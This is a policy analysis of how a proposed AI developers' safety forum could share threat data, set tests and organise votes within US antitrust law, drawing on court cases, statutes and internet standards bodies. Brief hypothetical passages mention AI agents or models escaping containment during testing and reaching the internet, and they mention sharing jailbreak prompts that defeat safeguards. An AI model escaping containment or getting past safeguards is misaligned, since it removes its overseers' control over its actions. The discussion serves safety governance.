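Suppose SAFA required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within a day, a rule that Meta could meet only by keeping its weights private. If an Anthropic employee then answered a question about the rule on SAFA's letterhead, and Anthropic's sales staff showed the answer to a hospital considering a Meta model, the case would closely resemble *Hydrolevel*, and SAFA itself could have to pay damages. If the founders signed up friendly companies to outvote an expert panel that had found a safe way to publish weights, the case would resemble *Allied Tube*.

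Neither case entitles Meta to a rule it likes. Plastic conduit could fairly have been excluded if experts had found that it gave off dangerous fumes in a fire. A rule that burdens open weights is much easier to defend if independent experts have examined the evidence, Meta has had a chance to respond, and developers can comply in some other way, such as by passing a worst-case test. The one-day rule specifies a method that only closed developers have, whereas a rule that set the acceptable level of risk would let each company find its own method.

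### The agenda in order of legal risk

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a lawyers' guide to the subject, separates the exchange of threat data, which resembles long-accepted work in cybersecurity, from talks about capabilities, release timing and the pace of innovation, which come closer to the line. Applied to the forum's agenda, that gives roughly this order:

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What would raise the risk |
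|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data and incident reports | Usually lawful | Reports that reveal customers, prices or unreleased products |
| Common tests | Judged by effects, and usually lawful | Tests that favour their authors' products, or that rivals can't get access to |
| Release thresholds | Uncertain | A promise that no member will release a model above the threshold |
| Agreement to delay products or slow development | Dangerous; a court might condemn it outright | Any deal on dates, or on how much to spend on training |

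Sharing threat data has the firmest legal support. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce federal competition law, said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covered technical facts such as the signature of an attack. Anthropic would be sharing similar information if it told Meta which prompts defeat a safeguard, and it would not need to say which customer found them or what that customer pays.

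Shared tests are somewhat riskier, because whoever writes a test influences which models look safe. AI Central, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, makes this objection to the testing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already share. It also cites an April analysis in ProMarket, which argued that Project Glasswing could violate Section 1. Only members of that consortium could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview to look for flaws in critical systems. A forum can answer much of this criticism by publishing its tests and letting any developer use them.

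A release threshold works like an ordinary safety standard if the forum publishes a score above which it considers a model dangerous and each company decides how to respond. If members instead promise one another not to sell any model above that score, they have agreed to limit what they produce. They could argue that the restriction benefits customers in that market, who want models that won't attack other people's systems. That argument is weaker when the people in danger will never buy the product.

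An agreement among developers to delay releases is hard to defend under competition law. Even a rule that every developer must wait three months before publishing weights would restrict how companies release their products, and almost all of the burden would fall on open-weight developers. A rule that a company must stop its tests after one of its own agents escapes is legally safer, because its rivals can keep competing in the meantime.

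In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to work together to control exhaust pollution, a purpose nobody disputed. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the agreement to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting the charge. A forum that begins by sharing research on containment could also become a way to delay that work if slower progress suited all its members.

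### How to run the meetings

Members should send safety engineers, not sales or product-planning staff. A competition lawyer who works for the forum and not for any of the companies should approve each agenda in advance and attend, with authority to end a conversation. The forum should keep minutes of what members discussed and why they chose a rule. Members should not discuss prices, customers, costs, training budgets or launch dates, even informally outside the meetings.

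Reports of security incidents need the same care, because they often involve unreleased products. Suppose an engineer writes that "our next model, due in March, got out during a test for our largest banking customer". The forum's staff could circulate this as "a model under test reached the internet through an open software server". Members would still learn which weakness to fix, but nothing about the launch or the customer. Musk's mutual inspections would give rivals the information this procedure removes.

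Membership should be open to any developer that meets written, objective criteria, and outsiders should be able to read and comment on draft rules. Companies must also stay free to adopt a stricter rule or reject the common one. Letting companies reject the common rule makes the forum less useful, but the more a rule affects which products reach the market, the more it needs government backing if it is to be binding.

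### Clearance letters and protective statutes

Before it starts, a forum can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026) reports that the department restarted the letters on 8 July 2026, after a break that began in 2021. It had issued more than 150 in the thirty years before that, usually within three to six months. A forum that applied in mid-December 2026 could therefore expect an answer between March and June 2027, after the White House task force's likely end in February. Morrison Foerster warns that staff shortages could delay the answer further.

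Applicants for a business review letter must give the Department of Justice all relevant data, and the letter does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. The department can also withdraw a letter. On 5 August, four weeks after reviving the programme, it withdrew one it had given to a shareholder advisory firm in 1987 (A&O Shearman, *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services*, 2026). A letter is still worth requesting for incident sharing and common tests, because a clear description of the plan would reassure the members and help keep them to it.

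Competitors have little general guidance on how to collaborate lawfully. AI Central reports that in December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one by July.

Three federal statutes offer more than an opinion:

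- The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 makes courts judge a standards body's work by its effects, and limits plaintiffs to their actual loss if the body has notified both agencies. The body's procedures must provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The act has no expiry date, but it protects only the body itself. Anthropic or Meta could still owe triple damages for what they did inside it.
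- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which the 2004 act amended, gives similar protection to companies in a joint research venture. It could cover joint work on test methods if the members notify the agencies, but not an agreement about when to sell.
- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange cyber threat data without antitrust liability. Congress let it lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and then revived it for short periods. ArcaMax reported in 2026 that political objections had held up a long-term renewal, so a forum's lawyers must confirm that the act is in force before members rely on it. It would not obviously cover a model's skill in biology.

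The White House's support for the Accord is no substitute for any of these. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court replied that officials who tacitly approve of an agreement can't make it legal unless Congress has given them the power. The Accord makes it less likely that the Trump administration would sue the six companies over their safety meetings, but it doesn't protect them from lawsuits by customers, state attorneys general or the next administration.

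### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver alongside his call for coordination on pace. But on 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told a Washington briefing that the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, which carried Bloomberg's report. He pointed to airlines as an industry where rivals help one another on safety.

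The two positions are compatible. Lehane was talking about safety work already under way, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* distinguishes that work from a broader agreement to slow or halt development. Amodei also wanted to discuss the pace of development, where the legal risk is much greater.

The Justice Department has not offered a waiver, but its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, said on 17 September that the government was considering whether to update its guidance on cybersecurity cooperation to deal with AI. He said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", but none had asked for one (Nylen, *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*, Bloomberg, 2026). The department had sounded less welcoming in April, when Omeed Assefi, then its acting antitrust chief, declined to discuss a reported partnership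 of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against Chinese copying of their models and said only that his staff monitored such things (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, Semafor, 2026).

*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" is a phrase from Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, who thinks such companies want barriers against new competitors. Two Biden-era officials also opposed an exemption. Mondaq quotes Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, as saying that existing laws already deal with dangerous products, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work.

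Smaller developers have their own reasons to object. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. His complaint resembles the one the plastic-conduit maker made to the Supreme Court, and a forum could answer it better if it let Cohere comment on its drafts.

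#### What lawyers and scholars recommend

Hua and Belfield, in a 2021 article also called *AI & Antitrust*, were among the first to study the conflict in detail. They examined ways AI companies might cooperate, mainly under EU law, including OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building human-level AI and to help it instead. They concluded that many forms of cooperation could raise legal problems but that careful design could reduce them. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett took on the hardest case, in which a model fails a danger test and every developer stops similar work. They considered versions ranging from voluntary pauses to a legal duty to pause, and named antitrust law as a particular obstacle.

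The 2026 debate is mostly about how unclear the law still is. An article in Just Security argues that it is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security, and that small start-ups are worse off because they can't spare the time for legal review. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room to coordinate than the debate over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request for an exemption as a ruse, though they too propose a way to hold safety talks.

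Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's poll opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance would probably be enough for the top half of the forum's agenda. Lawyers who refuse to let engineers exchange jailbreaks are worried about a small risk, and a clear government statement could remove much of it. It could not make an agreed delay safe, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

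#### The first lawsuit

On 18 September four consumers filed a class action in California, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint contains no leaked documents and does not claim the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, and treat Amodei's essay as an offer that the other companies accepted. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver as evidence of intent.

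The plaintiffs have a lot to prove. Companies may respond to a rival's announcement without agreeing to anything, and praise for an essay is not obviously a promise to slow down. But the complaint shows how little a plaintiff needs to file. A chief executive who supports a slower pace can lower the risk by saying what the company will do whether or not its rivals follow, and by keeping the subject out of the forum.

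#### The bill in Congress

On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), which would give companies a narrow protection from competition law. Companies could share information and help one another against covered AI security risks, including theft, distillation and weaponisation of American models by adversaries. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and, if sued, prove that they qualified for the protection. Price-fixing, boycotts and the division of markets would remain illegal. According to PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, the Attorney General could still ask a court to stop them.

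The protection for work against distillation could cause trouble in a forum that includes open-weight developers. If three closed developers jointly cut off a customer they accused of copying, the customer might call it a boycott by competitors. The forum could instead share the technical signs of fraudulent accounts and let each company decide whom to suspend.

A related House amendment may go further. It would have companies tell the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission about a "delay or limitation", the risk behind it and the scope of the proposed restriction (House Rules Committee, 2026). This suggests that some joint delays would qualify for protection. Asianet Newsable relayed a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that lawmakers had folded the Schiff-Banks bill into the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,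 2026) reported that Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December.

Unless Congress passes a law of this kind, members who want a release limit would be safer drafting one and jointly asking Congress to impose it than agreeing to one themselves. The protection for lobbying that Allied Tube failed to obtain does cover a genuine petition to a legislature. Each company would have to keep making its own release decisions while Congress considered the request.

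## Setting rules for membership and votes

Before the forum can publish a standard or send a request to Congress, its members have to agree on who may vote on the text and how many votes it needs. A company that keeps losing votes can leave a voluntary body, so the rules have to make an occasional defeat acceptable to Meta and Nvidia as well as to the closed developers. Internet companies have faced the same problem. The CA/Browser Forum gives two kinds of company separate votes, and the Internet Engineering Task Force tries to avoid voting. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium spent years arguing, partly about how it made decisions, and too few websites adopted the standard it wrote.

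### Who qualifies

李 reports that in September SAFA's founders had no clear definition of a "frontier model" and no membership rules, although the definition would determine which companies face evaluation. A forum could admit members by computing power, revenue, application or capability, and each test would produce a different group.

Computing power is the easiest criterion to check, because a developer knows how much it used before it releases anything. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations in training. But a developer can get a strong model with less computing power by using better methods or by distilling someone else's model. A compute threshold would therefore admit a company that used a lot of computing power to train a mediocre model, and could miss one that used less to train a more dangerous model.

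Revenue shows which companies can afford the work, but it is a poor measure of risk. A test based only on AI revenue would also work poorly for Meta, whose money comes from advertising. Anthropic's draft bill avoids this problem by also counting companies with very large AI research budgets.

Nvidia's alliance admits companies by application. Nvidia's Mark Weatherford told an audience in Prague that vetting was necessary because there were some companies and organisations "you may not want to be part of this", according to Tech.eu. Vetting lets a host exclude bad actors, but applicants can't tell in advance whether they will pass. It also leaves the host too much discretion for a forum of competitors, where written, objective criteria are one of the legal safeguards.

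Capability is the membership criterion closest to the forum's concerns. The Frontier Model Forum already uses it, comparing a model with those in wide use for at least a year. The main drawback is that whoever writes the benchmark chooses the members. An outside institute such as AISI or CAISI could run the benchmark.

On a one-year test, Meta would qualify with Muse Spark and Z.ai probably would too, but Nvidia's own models might not. Nvidia's case for membership rests more on the tools and models it publishes for others. An AI forum could follow the CA/Browser Forum, which admits companies for what they do and offers more than one way to qualify. It could admit any company that trains a model above the capability line, as well as any company whose published weights many other organisations run.

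Companies just below the membership threshold also need a way to take part. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*, a company that doesn't yet meet every criterion can become a probationary member for twelve months, a term the group it joins can renew. It can attend meetings and take part in discussions, but it can't propose ballots or vote on them. A start-up that expects its next model to meet the threshold could join an AI forum on the same terms and learn the containment rules before it needs them.

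### A voice without a vote

Smaller developers already complain that officials settled the August testing framework without them. Users and researchers also have an interest in the rules, but most have never had to contain a frontier model, and many would bear none of the burden of a rule. The CA/Browser Forum deals with this by letting some participants speak but not vote.

Its associate members have included auditing bodies, a European standards institute and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. They can attend meetings and write to the members' mailing list. Anyone who signs the patent agreement can join working groups as an "interested party". Members vote on a public mailing list, so outsiders can see how each company voted.

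Website owners, who buy the certificates, have no vote. In 2019, issuers asked their customers about a rule the forum was considering and collected thousands of comments, most of them opposed, according to DigiCert's *Three, Two, One, Liftoff on One-Year TLS Certificates*. The customers' views therefore reached the forum through companies that had their own reasons to vote against the rule. In an AI forum, hospitals and banks would likewise depend on their suppliers to pass on their views. They would do better if the forum had to publish an answer to every substantial comment before a vote.

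Money can also determine who gets to speak. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) found that the Web Consortium's group had vague rules on representation and charged for entry, which may have favored richer participants. A forum whose members include Google and Meta can afford to let academics and small companies join for free.

Governments are probably best as observers, the role the draft SAFE guidelines give them. If an American official could vote, developers in France or China would have more reason to stay away. An official who had voted for a rule would also find it awkward to conclude later that the rule was too weak or broke competition law.

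### Two groups with separate votes

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Specialised companies issue these certificates, and browser makers decide which issuers to trust. Issuers and browser makers both belong to the CA/Browser Forum, which writes common rules for certificates. The forum says it has no regulatory power.

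A proposal there has to pass in both groups, with two-thirds of the votes that issuers cast and half plus one of the votes on the browser side. The browser side also includes some makers of other software that relies on certificates. At least one company in each group must vote yes. Each company has one vote, whatever its size, and its subsidiaries have none. Abstentions don't count toward either total. More than half of the active members have to take part.

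In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to little more than a year. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that browser makers voted seven to none in favour and certificate issuers voted 20 to 11 against, so the proposal failed. It would also have failed if the votes had been pooled, by 20 to 18, because the issuers outnumbered the browser makers.

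Apple then acted alone, announcing in February 2020 that its Safari browser would reject any certificate issued from September that lasted more than 398 days. The Next Web explained in *Safari will soon reject any HTTPS certificate valid for more than 13 months* (2020) that visitors to a site with such a certificate would see a privacy warning. Entrust warned in *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) that Apple's systems might also stop trusting the issuer's root certificate, on which its other certificates depend.

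Google adopted the same limit for Chrome, and Cooper put the two companies' combined share of browser use at over 80%. Issuers had won the vote, but few websites would want a certificate that most browsers rejected. The browser makers had already failed twice to get shorter certificate lifetimes through the forum. In *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, security researcher Helme recalls predicting after the second failure that they would make their next attempt outside it.

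Rules that one company imposes can be hard for others to interpret. In *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, a May 2020 message to the CA/Browser Forum's mailing list, Santoni (2020) asked Apple to publish its policy in full. He understood that Apple would treat longer-lived certificates as a breach of its root policy, but he couldn't find this in the announcement. Two months later the browser makers asked the forum to write their separate requirements into the common rules, and issuers agreed by 15 votes to 4 (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC031*, 2020). Issuers had something to gain, because any issuer that wanted every browser to trust its certificates already had to meet the strictest demand of each.

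Apple returned in 2025 with a proposal to cut the maximum from 398 days to 47, in steps from March 2026 to March 2029. It argued that the information in a certificate goes out of date, that browsers can't rely on the existing systems for cancelling bad certificates, and that shorter lives limit the damage from an issuer's mistakes. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives the result:

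| Group | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuers | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Browser makers | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The 2025 limit was far stricter than the one issuers rejected in 2019. Yet six companies that voted no then, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, voted yes in 2025, and three others, including Entrust, abstained.

The browsers' power to reject certificates probably explains much of the change. By 2025 every issuer knew that Apple could impose a limit without the forum's approval. Voting no would have achieved little, while taking part gave issuers some influence over the timetable. *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* (Davidson, 2025) reports that the proposal went through several versions, with comments from issuers and their customers. Some issuers may have been persuaded, and others, such as Sectigo, had already supported shorter lifetimes in 2019. The tally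 doesn't show how many voted yes because they agreed with the proposal.

AI developers can't put that kind of pressure on one another. Anthropic can't stop a Meta model from working on other people's computers, and Meta can't force Anthropic to publish anything. If an AI forum copied the two-group rule, it would prevent either side from imposing a standard on the other, but it wouldn't create the pressure that persuaded the issuers to agree.

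The rule also has a weakness when few members vote. In November 2025, a separate ballot on certificates for signing software passed with seven issuers in favour and two abstaining. The CA/Browser Forum's *Results of Ballot CSC-31* (2025) lists only one vote from the other group, cast by Microsoft. Since the proposal needed at least one yes from each group, Microsoft could have stopped it by voting no. An AI forum would have much smaller groups, so it should require a fixed number of yes votes from each rather than a share of the votes cast.

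### Sixty-four ways to vote

The six companies that signed the Accord can illustrate the effect of each rule. Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI form one group and Meta, Nvidia and xAI the other. If every company votes yes or no, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations of votes.

| Rule | Combinations that pass | Who can block a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 1 | Any one company |
| Two-thirds of all members (four of six) | 22 | Any three companies |
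| Two votes from each group | 16 | Any two companies in the same group |

Under the two-thirds rule, a proposal passes with four, five or six yes votes, which can happen in 15, 6 and 1 ways respectively, for a total of 22. Under the two-group rule, it needs at least two yes votes from each group of three. Each group can supply these in four ways, since any of three pairs or all three members can vote yes, so the proposal can pass in 4 × 4 = 16 ways.

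All 16 of those combinations also pass under the two-thirds rule. Six more pass only under the two-thirds rule, and in each of them a whole group votes yes and gets a single vote from the other. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could win over xAI and adopt a rule that developers must be able to withdraw any dangerous model within a day, which Meta and Nvidia can't meet without giving up open weights. Meta, Nvidia and xAI could also persuade Google to support a lenient test for open models against the wishes of OpenAI and Anthropic.

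These counts aren't probabilities. When a proposal affects open and closed developers differently, companies will tend to vote with their own group, so the six combinations could come up often. On a question such as how to preserve an agent's activity log, they might rarely occur.

Separate groups matter more as the forum grows. If twelve smaller open-weight developers joined Meta's group, the forum would have 18 members and a two-thirds majority would be 12. The 15 companies on the open side could then pass any proposal without a vote from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. If a proposal needed a majority in each group, it would still need two of those three. Meta might be less pleased, because it would have only one of the 15 votes in its own group and could be outvoted on matters such as the cost of audits.

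Deciding who belongs to which group is harder for AI than for certificates. The CA/Browser Forum tells a company that qualifies for both groups to choose one. OpenAI and Google have published weights, so under that rule they could choose the open group. Anthropic would be alone in the closed group, and OpenAI, Google and xAI would have three of the five votes in the open group. With Anthropic's support, they could pass a measure in both groups over the objections of Meta and Nvidia, so separate votes would no longer protect those two companies. A charter can prevent this by assigning each founder to a group and requiring a group's consent before anyone moves into it.

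### Answering objections instead of counting them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that computers use to communicate over the internet. Anyone can take part and there is no formal membership, so it would be hard to decide who could vote. The IETF works by "rough consensus", which *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) explains.

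The chair of a working group asks whether anyone "can't live with" a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone agrees with it, because engineers can nearly always think of something they would prefer. The group may accept an objection and change the text, or convince the objector that the problem is tolerable. If neither happens, the group can still decide that the problem isn't worth fixing. The chair then has to judge whether the group really considered the objection, and explain to the objector why the text won't change. The objector can appeal.

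Resnick illustrates this with two deliberately extreme cases. In one, a hundred people support a new protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus, however many people declare the protocol ready.

In the other example, half a dozen experts are developing a protocol, and one of them wants to replace a well-tested method with a more elegant one that works especially well on his company's hardware. The rest explain why they prefer the well-tested method. He then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to write in on his side. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. Here five people can have rough consensus against a hundred, because the group has already answered the only objection. Steel companies once packed a meeting to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical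 code, and a chair who followed Resnick would have ignored how many people they brought.

IETF chairs sometimes ask a room to hum for or against an idea to help decide where to start the discussion. The loudest hum isn't supposed to win. Resnick also rejects bargains in which two people each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal, because the finished standard then has two faults. In an AI forum, OpenAI might stop criticising a weak test for open models if Meta stopped criticising a weak containment rule, which would satisfy both companies but leave the public less safe.

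Suppose five of the Accord's signatories support the one-day withdrawal rule and Meta objects that nobody can recall published weights. A vote would be five to one, but under rough consensus the five would have to answer Meta's objection, and they might find that a worst-case test before publication deals with the same danger. If Meta instead objected that preserving agent logs would take too much storage, and the others showed that the logs were small, the chair could record the objection and move on.

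The method depends heavily on the chair. Six rivals would trust a chair only if that person works for none of them, understands the technology and has to give reasons in writing, and if appeals go to a panel that includes outsiders. Resnick's account also partly describes how the IETF ought to work. He admits that participants often treat hums as votes, and that older guidance described rough consensus as the "dominant view" of a group. In *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), a reviewer complained that an earlier draft was in effect changing IETF practice, not just clarifying it.

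Some objections have no technical answer yet. For example, neither Anthropic nor the signatories of the open-weights letter have decisive evidence on whether open models help attackers more than defenders, so no chair could honestly call that question settled.

### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, faced that kind of dispute from 2011 to 2019. Browsers had begun to offer a Do Not Track setting, which sent websites a signal that the user didn't want to be followed around the web. The W3C formed a group to decide how websites should respond to the signal. Its participants included web companies, privacy advocates, researchers and the advertising industry.

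Tene and Hughes write that a moral disagreement underlay the technical one. Some participants thought it wrong to collect people's browsing data at all, while others claimed a right to use it and said their businesses depended on it. After more than two years, the group still hadn't agreed on what "tracking" meant.

The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the advertising industry, proposed limiting how companies kept the addresses of pages a user visited. Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) explains that companies could still have recorded that someone who looked at hotels was "interested in travel". Users who didn't want targeted advertising would have had to use the industry's own opt-out, according to Out-Law News' *Targeted advertising to be subject to 'do not track' standard*. HotHardware's *W3C Working Group Rejects Advertiser's Do Not Track Proposal*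 adds that the advertisers' text and the W3C working group's own draft differed on when data counted as anonymous and on limits to unique identifiers, the codes that let a company recognise a returning user.

In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected the advertisers' text. W3C's *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track* quotes their finding that it was "at odds with our chartered aims and the weight of group consensus". The chairs gave their reasons in about 40 pages, but Fielding, who worked for Adobe, objected that they had weighed complaints about the advertisers' proposal but not about the draft they kept.

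The advertisers left that September. In a letter to the W3C, Mastria (2013) complained that the group had no legitimate procedure. He could quote an opponent, the privacy researcher Jonathan Mayer, who had written when he resigned in July that "this is not process: this is the absence of process". Swire (2013), who had just stepped down as co-chair, replied the same day that the group had spent months on the advertisers' ideas. He thought people often blamed procedure when they lost on substance, and he could see no standard that both sides would actively support.

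An advertising lobby and a privacy researcher made the same complaint about procedure, so the rules were probably unclear. Clearer rules would have spared the group a second quarrel and produced a decision, but advertisers could still have ignored that decision. Consumer Watchdog reports that in a poll of the group that autumn, 26 people voted against continuing on the terms the group's leaders proposed.

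Nobody outside the group forced the two sides together. Members of Congress had introduced bills on tracking, but as Consumer Watchdog noted early on, websites had no obligation to honour the signal that browsers sent. In 2012 Microsoft decided to switch the setting on by default, which gave websites a reason to doubt that the signal reflected a user's choice. Tene and Hughes think this may have ended a process that had already stalled.

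The group's remaining members carried on for years. Jia (2019) announced the group's closure on 17 January 2019 because adoption had not gone ahead, and W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, the final specification, also notes that there was no sign of planned support. Advertisers lost nothing by ignoring Do Not Track, whereas Apple had been able to change the certificate business within months of losing a vote because a certificate that browsers reject is almost worthless.

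An AI forum could end up like the W3C group if it began with the dispute over open weights, which is also about which businesses may exist. It could at least avoid that group's procedural mistakes. The founders should define terms such as "incident" and "frontier model" in the charter, before anyone votes on rules that use them, and set an end date for each discussion. The W3C kept extending its group's mandate, whereas a CA/Browser Forum proposal fails automatically if voting hasn't begun within 90 days of its latest version.

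### A rule for each subject

No single voting rule suits the whole agenda. Members need strong protection when a proposed rule could eliminate their business, but the same protection would only slow down work on a containment checklist.

| Subject | Suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content of incident reports, vulnerability disclosure, containment of models under test | Rough consensus | Most objections have a technical answer |
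| Deadlines and other numbers in those rules | Two-thirds of all members | Engineering can't show that 72 hours is right and 96 is wrong |
| Protection of model weights | Two votes from each group | Closed developers bear most of the cost |
| Tests before release | Two votes from each group | A test can favour either way of distributing models |
| Limits on release or pace | Each company decides for itself | A vote can't safely bind anyone |
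| The charter, the groups and the voting rules | Unanimity among the founders | A majority could otherwise remove the minority's protection |

The two-group rule protects closed developers as well as open ones. Without it, Meta, Nvidia and xAI would need only one more vote to require defences against the most capable spy agencies. Those defences would be expensive for Anthropic but would cost the other three little once they had published their own weights.

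If changing the charter requires a unanimous vote, one company can block changes for years. The founders can reduce this risk by putting very little in the charter and writing everything else as ordinary rules. They might also agree to review the charter after two years, when they will know which subjects caused trouble.

Members must stay free to reject any standard the forum adopts by vote. The vote decides what the forum publishes under its name and what auditors can measure companies against. Even a nonbinding standard on release limits could be risky under competition law, so companies that want Congress to impose a limit would do better to sign a joint request in their own names. If Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused, Congress would know each company's position, and Meta would have no reason to leave the forum.

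## Checking compliance and making breaches costly

A developer that has adopted a forum standard may want to ignore it when a rival is about to launch. The other members will be slower to comply if they expect it to get away with this. The forum therefore needs a way to detect breaches and penalties that outweigh the gains from them. Companies have made public promises about AI safety since 2023, and the results suggest that promises alone provide neither detection nor sufficient penalties.

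### How companies kept earlier promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They scored the 15 companies that signed that year and Apple, which signed in 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

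The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple, in last place, 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. This doesn't show that membership improved their conduct, because companies with large safety teams were probably more likely to join.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. The study's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17% and its main text gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.

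These scores measure only what companies disclose about their practices. A company may protect its weights well and say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Meta had also published the weights of its main models, which left it with less to protect, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the commitment suited some companies poorly. Even so, more than a year after signing, most of these companies had given outsiders no way to tell whether they had acted on the commitment.

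All 16 companies easily earned the point for joining a body that shares information, because they all belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. A forum that treated attendance as compliance would make the same mistake of rewarding membership alone. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify the evidence that would show a company had met it, and suggest a public progress report after six months.

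Disclosure may have worsened since then. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that developers' average score on an annual transparency index fell from 58 to 40 between 2024 and 2025. But the index's researchers also added indicators and companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, published a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta came fourth and xAI failed. Nvidia was not among the nine. Four of the companies got an F for governance and accountability, according to the institute's two-page summary.

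The grades are a panel's opinions, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. A finding that depends less on the panel's judgment is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that voluntary rules were weakening before governments had replaced them with anything durable.

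The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical makers everywhere faced the prospect of stricter laws. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which made membership conditional on following six codes of practice on subjects such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. Members assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that fell behind.

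King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996. Federal law required factories to report their toxic emissions, so they did not have to rely on what companies said about the programme. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and adjusted for each factory's size and industry. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Companies outside the programme may have differed in ways the data did not capture, but the study found no sign that joining made a company cleaner.

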